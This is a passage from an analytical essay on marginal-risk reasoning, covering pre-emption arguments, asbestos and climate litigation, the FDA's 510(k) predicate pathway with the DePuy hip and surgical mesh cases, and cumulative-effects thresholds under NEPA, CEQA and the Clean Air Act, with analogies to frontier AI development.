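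Pre-emption is seldom complete. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, where companies buy permits to emit carbon dioxide, a permit that one company doesn't need may go to another. But not all emissions require permits, and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground. Cutting a tonne therefore probably lowers total emissions, but by less than a tonne. Venkatesh cites John Broome's estimate that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm. If other people's emissions would replace 80% of what the driver saved by staying at home, the figure falls to 20 cents. The earlier formula for several sources of risk includes the same adjustment.

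The argument is much weaker when others are merely behaving just as badly. In the earlier example of two careless virus laboratories, one laboratory's leaks don't replace the other's. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes reason marginally, and may consider the risk from one more laboratory relatively low if several already work with the same virus. That makes sense for dangerous knowledge, which the other laboratories will produce anyway, but not for leaks. Williams and colleagues add that biosecurity research has strict oversight, which frontier AI lacks.

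### How courts have answered

Courts normally ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Doctors couldn't determine whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so every employer would have escaped liability under the usual test. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

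Even a small increase in risk can make a defendant liable. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), asbestos in the general environment gave an office worker a 24 in a million risk of mesothelioma, and exposure at the employer's factory raised it to about 28 in a million. The UK Supreme Court held the employer liable, although the general environment was much more likely to have caused the disease.

Williams and colleagues use asbestos as an analogy for cases where several AI models contribute to one person's injury. In their example, a worker has been exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. This is harder than *Fairchild*, where nobody knew who had caused the disease, because here everyone knows that no single company could have prevented it. Parfit's test for membership of the group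 doesn't settle the matter, because any four of the five companies could together have saved the worker.

Some courts have allowed defendants to be held liable for contributing to a harm that would have happened without them. In a 1920 Minnesota case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire from a locomotive merged with other fires and burned a landowner's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fires would have done the same damage alone. Katz, writing about consumer purchases, defends a similar distinction between contributing to a harm and making a difference to it.

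In these cases, courts decided who should pay for an injury after it had happened. The asbestos employers had already broken a duty to protect their workers, so the rulings don't show that every small increase in risk is wrong.

The climate cases are closer to a decision about future risk. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency argued that regulating new cars would do too little about global warming for Massachusetts to have a right to sue, especially because emissions from China and India were growing. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. It reasoned that governments usually deal with large problems in small steps, and that a cut in American emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did.

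The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019), when it upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Netherlands produced only about half a percent of the world's emissions. The court rejected this as a defence, because every country could then avoid its responsibility by pointing to its own small share or to other countries.

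In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument. It was enough that reasonable measures Switzerland failed to take had a real prospect of reducing the harm. The applicants didn't have to show that those measures would have prevented it. The International Court of Justice said in a 2025 advisory opinion that a state can be responsible for climate damage even if many others contributed to it.

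The pre-emption argument has had more success in court. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. One reason was that Shell could comply with the part of the order covering its customers' emissions by no longer reselling other producers' fuel. Other companies would then take over the trade, and total emissions would not fall. The environmental group Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court. The two Dutch rulings are compatible, since a country reduces emissions slightly when it burns less fuel, but a trader may not reduce them at all if its customers buy the same fuel elsewhere.

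### When the argument succeeds

Parfit gives a case where taking part is right. One man has tricked another into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A third person can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the third person should do it, because the poisoned man was certain to die anyway and the act saves a life, and that the poisoner is the real murderer.

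George's case may be similar if the other scientist would pursue more dangerous research, a possibility Venkatesh mentions. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another blog post, argues that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm, morality doesn't require someone to refuse when refusing would achieve nothing, and the fault lies with those who cause the harm. Anthropic's collective-action argument has this structure, since it combines a claim about what rivals would do anyway with a claim about the good the company hopes to do at the frontier.

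Someone who joins a harmful project to do some separate good needs strong evidence that the harm would happen anyway. Suppose a project will kill 1,000 people, and an engineer who could join it is 95% sure that someone equally capable would take her place. If she refuses, there is a 5% chance that the project stops, which saves 50 lives in expectation, so joining has to do more good than that. She would also need to know how quickly the project could replace her, because a six-month delay may save lives even if the project goes ahead. The separate good also has to depend on her joining, because good she could do from outside is no reason to take part.

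Someone who argues that others will create the risk anyway will find it hardest to show that their plans don't depend on hers. Parfit holds that a person should do more than make the best choice given how everyone else behaves. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade the others. If two companies each justify a dangerous project by pointing to the other's plans, neither has shown that the harm is inevitable, because an agreement between them might prevent it.

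## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

AI developers have used marginal criteria for only a few years, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied a similar rule to medical devices since 1976. Most of the devices it regulates reach the market through this rule, called the 510(k) pathway after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which the FDA calls the predicate, but doesn't have to show that the device is safe in absolute terms.

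### How the test works

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guide for manufacturers, sets out the test. Reviewers ask up to four questions in order:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it fails.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics, with no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features? If so, it passes.
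3. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the device fails.
4. If it doesn't, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

A device that fails the comparison with an earlier device can still reach the market by other routes. The strictest is premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must show with clinical data that the device itself is safe and effective.

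If $r$ is the risk to each patient, the 510(k) test requires roughly that

$$r_{\text{new}} \le r_{\text{predicate}}$$

Like the French railway rule GAMAB, this allows no added risk if the new device simply replaces the old one.

But for someone who needs a new hip, the added risk of an implant depends on what the surgeon would otherwise have used, which may not be the predicate. Under 510(k), the manufacturer chooses the predicate, and it may be an old device that surgeons no longer use. A new device can therefore match its predicate and still be much worse than its competitors.

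The law excludes a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. It doesn't exclude a device that the manufacturer recalled voluntarily, and most recalls are voluntary.

### Predicate creep

When Congress created the system, thousands of devices were already on sale, many of which the FDA had never reviewed for safety. Congress allowed manufacturers to use any device legally marketed before 28 May 1976 as a predicate. A device cleared by comparison with one of these could then serve as the predicate for the next, so some chains of comparison go back to an unreviewed device.

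In predicate creep, each device in such a chain differs slightly from the one before, until the last has little in common with the first. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, attributes this partly to vague definitions of "intended use" and "indications for use". Manufacturers could interpret these terms generously and reviewers applied them inconsistently, so the FDA cleared greatly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. Manufacturers may also cite several predicates, for example to combine features from two devices in one.

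Small losses of safety can accumulate just as small additions to AI risk can, because even a good clinical trial would miss most of them. Suppose 3% of patients with the predicate need a second operation within five years, and a new design raises this to 4%. A study would need about 5,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for uplift trials. Many manufacturers obtain 510(k) clearance without a clinical study.

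### The DePuy hip

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the full chain of earlier devices behind the ASR XL Acetabular Cup System, an artificial hip socket from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns directly against a metal cup. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. The chain went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 components for the socket and 15 heads and sleeves for the ball.

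DePuy had sold a related ASR system for resurfacing hips since 2003, and the Australian joint registry had already reported in 2007 that patients with it often needed another operation, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. The registry reported the same problem with the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the US clearance. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". It recalled the device worldwide in 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients needed a second operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined.

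The two metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles, which doctors linked to unexplained pain and to inflammation around the joint. Blood tests later showed that an implant might be failing even when the patient felt no pain. The University of Strathclyde, whose researchers studied the implants, puts the compensation awarded at more than £4.5 billion. Other metal-on-metal hips had problems too. Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan (2012), in *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, report that more than 500,000 US patients had received one, and that one type failed in nearly half of cases within six years.

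Congress put these implants in class III, the highest risk class, and intended such devices to go through premarket approval. It allowed comparison with predicates, through the 510(k) pathway, only as a temporary measure. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending the exception. Ardaugh and colleagues found that 19 types of class III device could still use it at the end of 2012. The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, forty years after the exception began, and no such hip has obtained it since.

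The ASR XL would have failed a marginal criterion that used ordinary hip replacements as the baseline. About 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, compared with roughly 3% for hip replacements in general. A fairly small trial, with about 115 patients in each group, could detect that difference. The case is therefore better evidence against badly chosen baselines and against inferring safety from similar designs than against every comparison with existing risk. But the trial would have taken five years, and avoiding such delays is one of the main reasons for the 510(k) pathway.

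### Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh has a similar history. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a synthetic sling for urinary incontinence, and the manufacturer recalled it in 1999 because it was eroding patients' tissue. By then it was a predicate for other products. Heneghan and colleagues (2017) traced 61 mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse back to ProteGen and one older mesh. In 2016 the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into class III, which required manufacturers to show that their products were safe and effective, rather than comparable to an earlier device. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown this.

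### What the recall studies found

The hip and the mesh are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often the pathway fails. Two studies in the medical journal JAMA covered many more devices.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied the 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices descended from a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% interval 3.59 to 11.40).

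A sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the later devices inherited a flaw. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators and infusion pumps, are dangerous whenever they fail, so both the predicate and the later devices based on it are more likely to have serious recalls. Matching can remove only part of this effect.

The second study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023), covers far more devices. It used an algorithm to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had issued Class I recalls, or less serious Class II recalls, for 11.4% of them. About 6% had cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points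 more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none.

That increase is large, but only about 280 devices (0.8%) were in this group. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. A ban on such predicates would be easy to justify but would prevent few recalls.

The study also found that devices citing more predicates were slightly more likely to be recalled, which fits the worry about combining features from several sources. But devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to be recalled, the opposite of what we would expect if old predicates were the main problem. This is possibly because faults in a product with a long record have had time to emerge.

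Both studies count recalls, which are an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults may recall more devices than a careless one. A recall's class can also be misleading. The FDA put the 2010 ASR recall in Class II, according to its *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), so a study that counted only Class I recalls would have missed it.

### AI devices and their predicates

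The FDA also clears most medical AI by comparison. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of AI-based devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. The researchers saw this as a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI devices.

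More recent figures are similar. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examines the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) pathway in 2024. Their manufacturers relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 50 (35%) had no AI. The FDA had cleared 97% of the predicates through the same pathway. These chains can also grow quickly. Among the 14 predicates that more than one device used that year, the median time between a predicate's clearance and its reuse was 1.4 years.

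A device without AI can be a reasonable predicate for one with AI. If two programs measure the same thing on the same kind of scan, the manufacturer can test whether the new one is as accurate. The comparison is less useful for faults that only the AI has, such as losing accuracy on patients unlike those in its training data. It is also less useful when the task changes. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, found 24 that had used the 510(k) pathway. Most differed modestly from their predicates, such as in their AI model or patient group, but three had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

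In April 2026, the FDA rejected a petition to exempt several kinds of AI software for radiology from some 510(k) requirements, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*. The agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it.

### The Institute of Medicine's conclusion

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) pathway. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. The committee thought that better administration could not solve the problem, because the law requires only a comparison. It recommended that the FDA stop trying to modify the process and instead design a new system that would check devices before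 sale and follow them closely afterwards. The committee held that clearance was not evidence of safety, though it did not say that most cleared devices were unsafe.

The FDA replied that it didn't want to abolish the pathway but was open to ideas for improving it. AdvaMed, the main US trade association for device manufacturers, said the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration because acting on them would replace a working system with an untried one. Defenders of the pathway cited a study by law professor Ralph Hall, which found that fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) submissions in the period he examined led to a Class I recall.

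The low rate of serious recalls is reasonable evidence that the pathway doesn't routinely let dangerous devices through. It doesn't show whether the FDA could recognise a dangerous device before clearing it, which was the committee's question. The rate also depends on which classes of recall it includes. Everhart and colleagues' figure of 11.4% is much higher mainly because it includes Class II recalls, and the ASR hip recall was Class II.

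Stricter review may not predict recalls well either. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Most characteristics of the devices and their premarket studies were not significantly associated with later recalls, and the researchers concluded that monitoring devices after approval is critically important. This supports the second half of the Institute of Medicine's proposal. But the study compared approved devices with one another, so it can't show how many dangerous devices the requirement for clinical data kept off the market.

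The industry also argues that clearance by comparison is faster. In 2022 the FDA agreed to cut the total time to a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 days in 2027, as MedTech Dive reported. A trial like the one that could have caught the problems with the ASR would take more than ten times as long. Delaying a real improvement does patients a lot of harm, and many small improvements to familiar devices would probably never justify a five-year trial. But the manufacturer only has to show that a device is equivalent to one patients can already get, and delaying an equivalent device does them much less harm.

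### Attempts to repair the pathway

In 2018 the FDA tried to move manufacturers away from old predicates. It considered publicly listing newly cleared devices that relied on them, starting with predicates more than ten years old. After public comments, it decided that age was the wrong test. An older implant may have years of safety evidence, while older software may lack modern protection against hacking. Everhart and colleagues' result on the age of predicates suggests that the FDA was right to reconsider.

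The 2023 draft guide looks at the quality of the predicate instead. It recommends that manufacturers choose one that:

- gained clearance through well-established test methods;
- has continued to perform as safely as expected, judging by reports of injuries and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- has had no recall because of its design.

For example, a manufacturer of infusion pumps should avoid a predicate with many reports of battery failures that seriously injured people. If no better predicate is available, the manufacturer should explain how the new pump avoids the fault. This is a sensible improvement because it at least prompts manufacturers to check whether the baseline itself is safe (the EU's code of practice for AI has a related idea in its "reference models"). But the guide is only a recommendation and doesn't change the legal test, so a manufacturer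 could ignore it and still gain clearance.

Even so, the industry has resisted it. In 2023 the law firm Covington warned in *Concerns for 510(k) sponsors after FDA proposes major shift* that the guide would drastically change how manufacturers find predicates. Al-Faruque reported in *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (2025) that AdvaMed and the device manufacturer Abbott later asked the FDA to withdraw the guide and two related drafts on implants and clinical data. They argued that the drafts went beyond the law and made the agency's expectations unpredictable. The objection has some merit, since manufacturers may treat a regulator's recommendations as requirements, but it is also a reason for Congress to change the law openly.

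The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists all three drafts as "Under Construction", a category for documents that the agency intends to develop as resources permit but has not put on either of its two priority lists. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, which for the predicate guide means by about December 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's main priorities for the following year include guidance on AI devices and surgical robots.

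Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that only Congress could close the loophole that lets new devices be cleared by comparison with recalled ones.

The most thorough reform so far replaces the predicate with fixed performance criteria. Citeline's *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications* describes the original draft, which proposed letting some manufacturers skip direct comparison with a predicate. The FDA adopted this option in 2019 and has since published criteria for simple, well-understood products such as urinary catheters and bone screws. A bone screw passes if it meets the required strength, regardless of how strong the previous screw was. The standard therefore can't shift gradually from one device to the next, although the FDA can revise it.

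In effect, this is an absolute criterion for each device, though the law still calls the result substantial equivalence. It remains optional, so a manufacturer whose device would fail the fixed criteria can look for a weaker predicate instead. It also works only where engineers know which measurements predict harm. A surgeon can learn a good deal about a bone screw from strength tests, but no comparable set of measurements exists for a chatbot that gives medical advice. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach, under which it would presumably judge such a device by what it can do rather than by which earlier device it resembles.

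## Environmental review: significance thresholds and cumulative effects

The FDA compares a new medical device with one earlier device. Environmental agencies have a different problem, because a project that adds little pollution to a valley may be one of hundreds polluting it. Several legal regimes have quite different rules for when such an addition counts.

### Deciding whether a project needs a full study

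The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, covers projects that the US government builds, funds or approves. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the agency in charge must write an environmental impact statement, a long study of the effects and the feasible alternatives. The agency usually writes a much shorter environmental assessment first to find out whether it needs the full statement. If it finds no significant effect, it publishes that finding and can go ahead.

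The significance threshold determines how much an agency has to study, but not what it may approve. The law firm Jones Day explains in *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* that NEPA is purely procedural and, unlike the Clean Air Act, sets no limit on harm. An agency could report that a dam will destroy a fishery and then build the dam, as long as no other law forbids it.

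As with AI releases, small additions can build up. Thirty logging projects that each raise the silt in a river by 2% of its original level could all pass a short assessment, but together they would raise it by 60%. The Senate committee behind the Act recognized this problem in 1969, when it complained that people were shaping the environment in small, steady steps that repeated the mistakes of earlier decades.

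In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, therefore required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carried them out. Under the regulations' definition, these cumulative effects can result from actions that are individually minor but collectively significant over time. The Council also barred agencies from getting below the significance threshold by splitting a project into small parts.

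### How the federal rule came and went

The Council deleted the definition in 2020, during President Trump's first term, and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Council to propose rescinding all its NEPA regulations. The rescission took effect in April 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made it final. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Council concluded that it had no authority to issue regulations binding on other agencies. This objection to the Council's power does not weaken the case for counting cumulative effects.

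In May 2025 the Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge an agency for studying too little. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the railway regulator for not looking closely enough at the additional drilling and refining that the line would bring. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that courts must give agencies substantial deference and that NEPA doesn't require an agency to assess separate projects that the one under review might lead to (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, 2025).

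The Court relied partly on the Act's reference to "the proposed action", according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. It also reaffirmed that an agency needn't analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. This rule is sensible for a single agency, since a railway regulator doesn't license oil wells. But it has the same weakness as the marginal criterion, because if every agency studies only what it controls, there may be no agency responsible for assessing the combined effects.

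The case was about harms that a project leads to, not the cumulative harms that it adds to, and the decision doesn't forbid agencies from counting either. Its main effect is that courts are now likely to accept an agency's choice of which harms to count.

As of late 2026, no government-wide regulation defines cumulative effects, and agencies follow their own procedures. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, many of these procedures were decades old when the Council withdrew its regulations, and were inconsistent with Congress's 2023 changes to NEPA. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and the Council told them in 2025 that this applies whether or not the effects are labeled cumulative. Agencies can still add up the effects of many projects, but they largely decide for themselves how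 thoroughly to do so.

### Two plans and one road

Ashdown Forest in Sussex, England, has large areas of heath that nitrogen from car exhaust can damage. European law required a full assessment of any plan likely to have a significant effect on such a site, "either individually or in combination" with others. But to decide which plans needed one, councils checked each plan separately against a threshold of 1,000 additional vehicles a day on any road within 200 metres of the site.

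Wealden District Council's housing plan would add 950 vehicles a day to one stretch of road beside the forest. The council called the effect neutral and did no further assessment. Its neighbours, Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority, then adopted a joint plan that would add 190 a day to the same road, bringing the combined increase to 1,140. The neighbours also skipped the full assessment, on the advice of Natural England, the government's conservation adviser.

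In *Wealden v SSCLG* (2017), Wealden successfully challenged its neighbours' plan in the High Court. Natural England argued that the threshold was cautious enough to cover combined effects, because a substantial number of plans would rarely affect the same place at the same time. Mr Justice Jay found this unscientific, especially when the planners knew both plans' figures and one was already close to the threshold. The government's lawyer accepted that a single plan adding 1,050 vehicles would have needed a full assessment. The judge could see no difference between that and 1,140 vehicles from two plans, since "the cars are the same and the nitrogen dioxide is the same".

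Wealden had missed the deadline for challenging Lewes, so the judge could act only against the park authority, whose share was 49 vehicles a day. The other two councils' shares came to 1,091, which was already over the threshold. The judge agreed that an extra 49 was not significant in itself, but held that the authority had to add up all three shares and go on to the next stage of assessment. This seems right, because otherwise every later plan could escape assessment on the ground that earlier plans had already crossed the threshold.

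The judge left some room for ignoring very small effects. If each plan added only 20 vehicles a day, it would take 50 plans to reach the threshold, and a planner could reasonably decide that that many plans were unlikely. But the ruling left councils without a threshold they could trust. Mid Sussex District Council concluded that, until there was new guidance, only plans that added no net traffic through the forest could skip the full assessment. This sets $\delta$ to zero for screening, which is safe but creates a lot of paperwork for plans that would hardly change anything.

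### When the air is already bad

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), the state's version of NEPA, requires more of an agency that finds a significant effect than NEPA does. The agency must reduce the harm where feasible, or explain in writing why the project's benefits outweigh it. Developers therefore have even more reason to argue that an effect is insignificant.

The leading case on that argument is the California Court of Appeal's *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990). A tyre factory in Hanford had nearly closed, with the loss of about 600 jobs, and its operator wanted cheaper energy. GWF proposed a coal power plant next door that would burn 288 tons a day. The San Joaquin Valley already had too much ozone, which was damaging its crops. The plant would emit gases that form ozone, but in its environmental report the city called these emissions insignificant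 because they were small compared with the county's existing emissions.

The court rejected this reasoning, which it called GWF's "ratio" theory, because it meant that "the greater the overall problem, the less significance a project has". The report should have assessed whether any additional amount was significant, given how serious the ozone problem already was. The court also objected that the report covered too small an area. The report listed 30 energy projects in the middle of the valley, although California's Attorney General had pointed out that developers planned some 116 more across the whole valley.

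The report contained two other mistakes. It assessed the chimney's emissions separately from those of the trucks and trains that would bring the coal. The court held that nobody can avoid CEQA by "chopping up a proposed project into bite-size pieces". The report also stated that particle pollution already exceeded both the state and federal limits, when it exceeded only the state limit. By the report's own figures, the plant would push it over the federal limit. Someone who assumes that the air is already too dirty for one more source to matter can easily miss the source that pushes pollution over a limit.

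In 1997 the same court applied this reasoning to noise in *Los Angeles Unified School Dist. v. City of Los Angeles*. Traffic noise was 72 decibels, above the recommended maximum of 70, and a development would add about 3 more. In its report, the city called the increase insignificant because the area was already noisy. But decibels are a logarithmic scale, so an increase of 3 meant adding about as much sound energy as was already there.

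### The "cumulatively considerable" test

In 1998 the California Resources Agency added an exception to its guidelines for applying CEQA. It let agencies ignore a project's "de minimis" contribution to an existing problem, one so small that conditions "would essentially be the same whether or not the proposed project is implemented". This is close to a marginal criterion whose baseline includes all other sources. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002), the California Court of Appeal struck down the exception, reasoning that it would reduce the need to study cumulative effects as the existing problem got worse.

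The test under CEQA is whether a project's effects are "cumulatively considerable". The agency adds the project's effects to those of past, current and probable future projects, and decides whether the total is significant. If it is, the agency decides whether the project's contribution is considerable in that context. The court held that the worse the existing problem is, the lower the threshold for treating a project's contribution as significant should be. But it rejected a "one molecule" rule, under which any addition would be significant once an area exceeded a standard.

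The difference between the approaches is how the largest addition an agency may ignore depends on the baseline $R(B)$:

$$\Delta \le k\,R(B) \qquad\qquad \Delta \le \delta \qquad\qquad \Delta \le \delta\big(R(B)\big)$$

In the ratio theory (left), $k$ is a fixed percentage and the threshold rises with the baseline. In the ordinary marginal criterion (middle), the threshold is fixed. In the Californian test (right), the threshold falls as the baseline rises.

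Suppose a factory would emit one ton of a pollutant a day, and that existing emissions are 50 tons a day in one county and 500 in another. If the threshold is 1% of existing emissions, the factory's emissions are significant in the cleaner county, where they add 2%, but not in the dirtier one, where they add 0.2%. A fixed threshold in tons per day treats the factory the same in both counties. Under the Californian test, its emissions are more likely to be significant in the dirtier county.

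A stricter threshold for a county with dirty air is justified if each additional ton of pollution does more damage there than in a cleaner county. If each ton does the same damage everywhere, the only reason to be stricter is that people in the dirtier county already bear more pollution than anyone should. That is an absolute argument, and it would be clearer to state it as a limit on total pollution. A stricter threshold where pollution is worst also encourages companies to build where the air is still clean.

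The court didn't say how far the threshold should fall, which makes the test hard to apply. After the ruling, the Resources Agency's former lawyer Maureen Gorsen told the planning newsletter CP&DR that "absolutely nobody knows" what "cumulatively considerable" means. The court did uphold a guideline that is easier to apply. An agency may find that a project's addition isn't considerable if the project complies with an approved plan for solving the whole problem, such as a regional air quality plan, unless there is substantial evidence that the addition matters anyway. The plan then addresses the combined effect of all projects, and each developer knows in advance what they have to do.

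The California rulings count against an AI company only if its model adds to the existing risk, as the coal plant added to the ozone, rather than mostly replacing a rival's model, as in case D. A company that argues only that the risk is already high is relying on the ratio theory.

### A cap on the total and a cap on the increase

The Clean Air Act uses a combined criterion, with numerical limits on both total pollution and the increase in pollution in areas that are still clean. US nuclear regulators also limit both totals and increases. The Act's limits on fine particles, called PM2.5 because they are at most 2.5 micrometres across, are an example. Concentrations below are yearly averages in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

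The national standard for fine particles (PM2.5) is an absolute limit on the total from all sources. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered it from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Most of the agency's scientific advisers had favoured a figure between 8 and 10, and a minority 10 to 11 (Jones 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). Even experts who agree that a limit is too lax may therefore disagree about the right one. Under Trump, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own standard, but the court unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). A month later another court ordered the EPA to name, by 6 February 2027, the areas that exceed the standard (Center for Biological Diversity 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*).

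If the standard were the only limit, companies could pollute every clean area up to 9. The Act therefore also has increments, which limit how far pollution may rise above a baseline. For PM2.5 the increment is 4 in most of the country and 1 in certain national parks and wilderness areas. The baseline is roughly the concentration when the first large new source in the area applied for a permit under the increment rules. It doesn't move when more sources arrive, so all of them share the same 4. If $C_0$ is the baseline concentration, the concentration $C$ in most clean areas must satisfy

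$$C \le \min(9,\; C_0 + 4)$$

| Baseline | Baseline plus increment | National standard | Room for new pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 9 | None |

The increment is the stricter limit where the baseline is below 5, and the national standard is stricter where the baseline is above 5. When the standard was 12, the dividing line was 8, so lowering the standard has made the increment irrelevant in many moderately clean places.

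A separate increment of 9 applies to the 24-hour average. A table that the Texas Secretary of State published in July 2026 lists a place where new pollution had used up 1.1 of the yearly 4 but 6 of the daily 9. A company that wanted to build there would probably reach the daily limit first.

### The exemption for small sources

Modelling every source in a region is expensive, so the EPA allows small additions with less analysis. Its 2018 *Guidance on Significant Impact Levels for Ozone and Fine Particles* recommends a significant impact level of 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre for the yearly average of PM2.5. The agency set this level when the standards were 12 and 15. Its method scales with the standard, so a standard of 9 implies a somewhat lower level.

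State and local permitting authorities can use the level at two stages. If a new factory would add less than 0.2 everywhere, they can usually approve it without modelling the other sources. If they do model all the sources and find that the area will exceed the standard, they can still approve a factory that adds less than 0.2 at the places and times of the violation, because the EPA considers that such a factory doesn't "contribute" to it. So small sources can usually get a permit even where total pollution exceeds the Act's cap.

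The EPA derived the figure from how much pollution readings vary with the weather and day-to-day changes at existing sources. It chose a level well within that variation, and argued that a smaller change could not be told apart from one that might have happened anyway. Consultants in the Wealden case similarly argued that 190 vehicles a day would be indistinguishable from natural year-to-year fluctuation. The judge replied that one could divide any large total into small amounts and dismiss each in the same way.

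His objection applies to the EPA's method too. A new factory raises pollution every year, while weather raises it only in some years and lowers it in others. Twenty-two factories that each added 0.19 at the same place would raise the concentration by 4.18, more than the entire increment, even though each was below the exemption level. Their emissions would count when the next large source applied for a permit, but by then the increment would be used up.

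The EPA has been unsure how far to trust the exemption. In 2010 it wrote a rule that exempted small additions automatically, although it warned that the exemption might be inappropriate where sources had already used up much of the standard or increment. It later admitted that the rule wrongly left permitting authorities no discretion to require more analysis, and a court struck the rule down in 2013 at the agency's request. In 2014 the EPA advised authorities to use the exemption only where the gap between existing pollution and the standard was larger than the exemption level. Under that advice, with a standard of 12 and existing pollution of 11.9, a factory adding 0.19 would have needed a full analysis.

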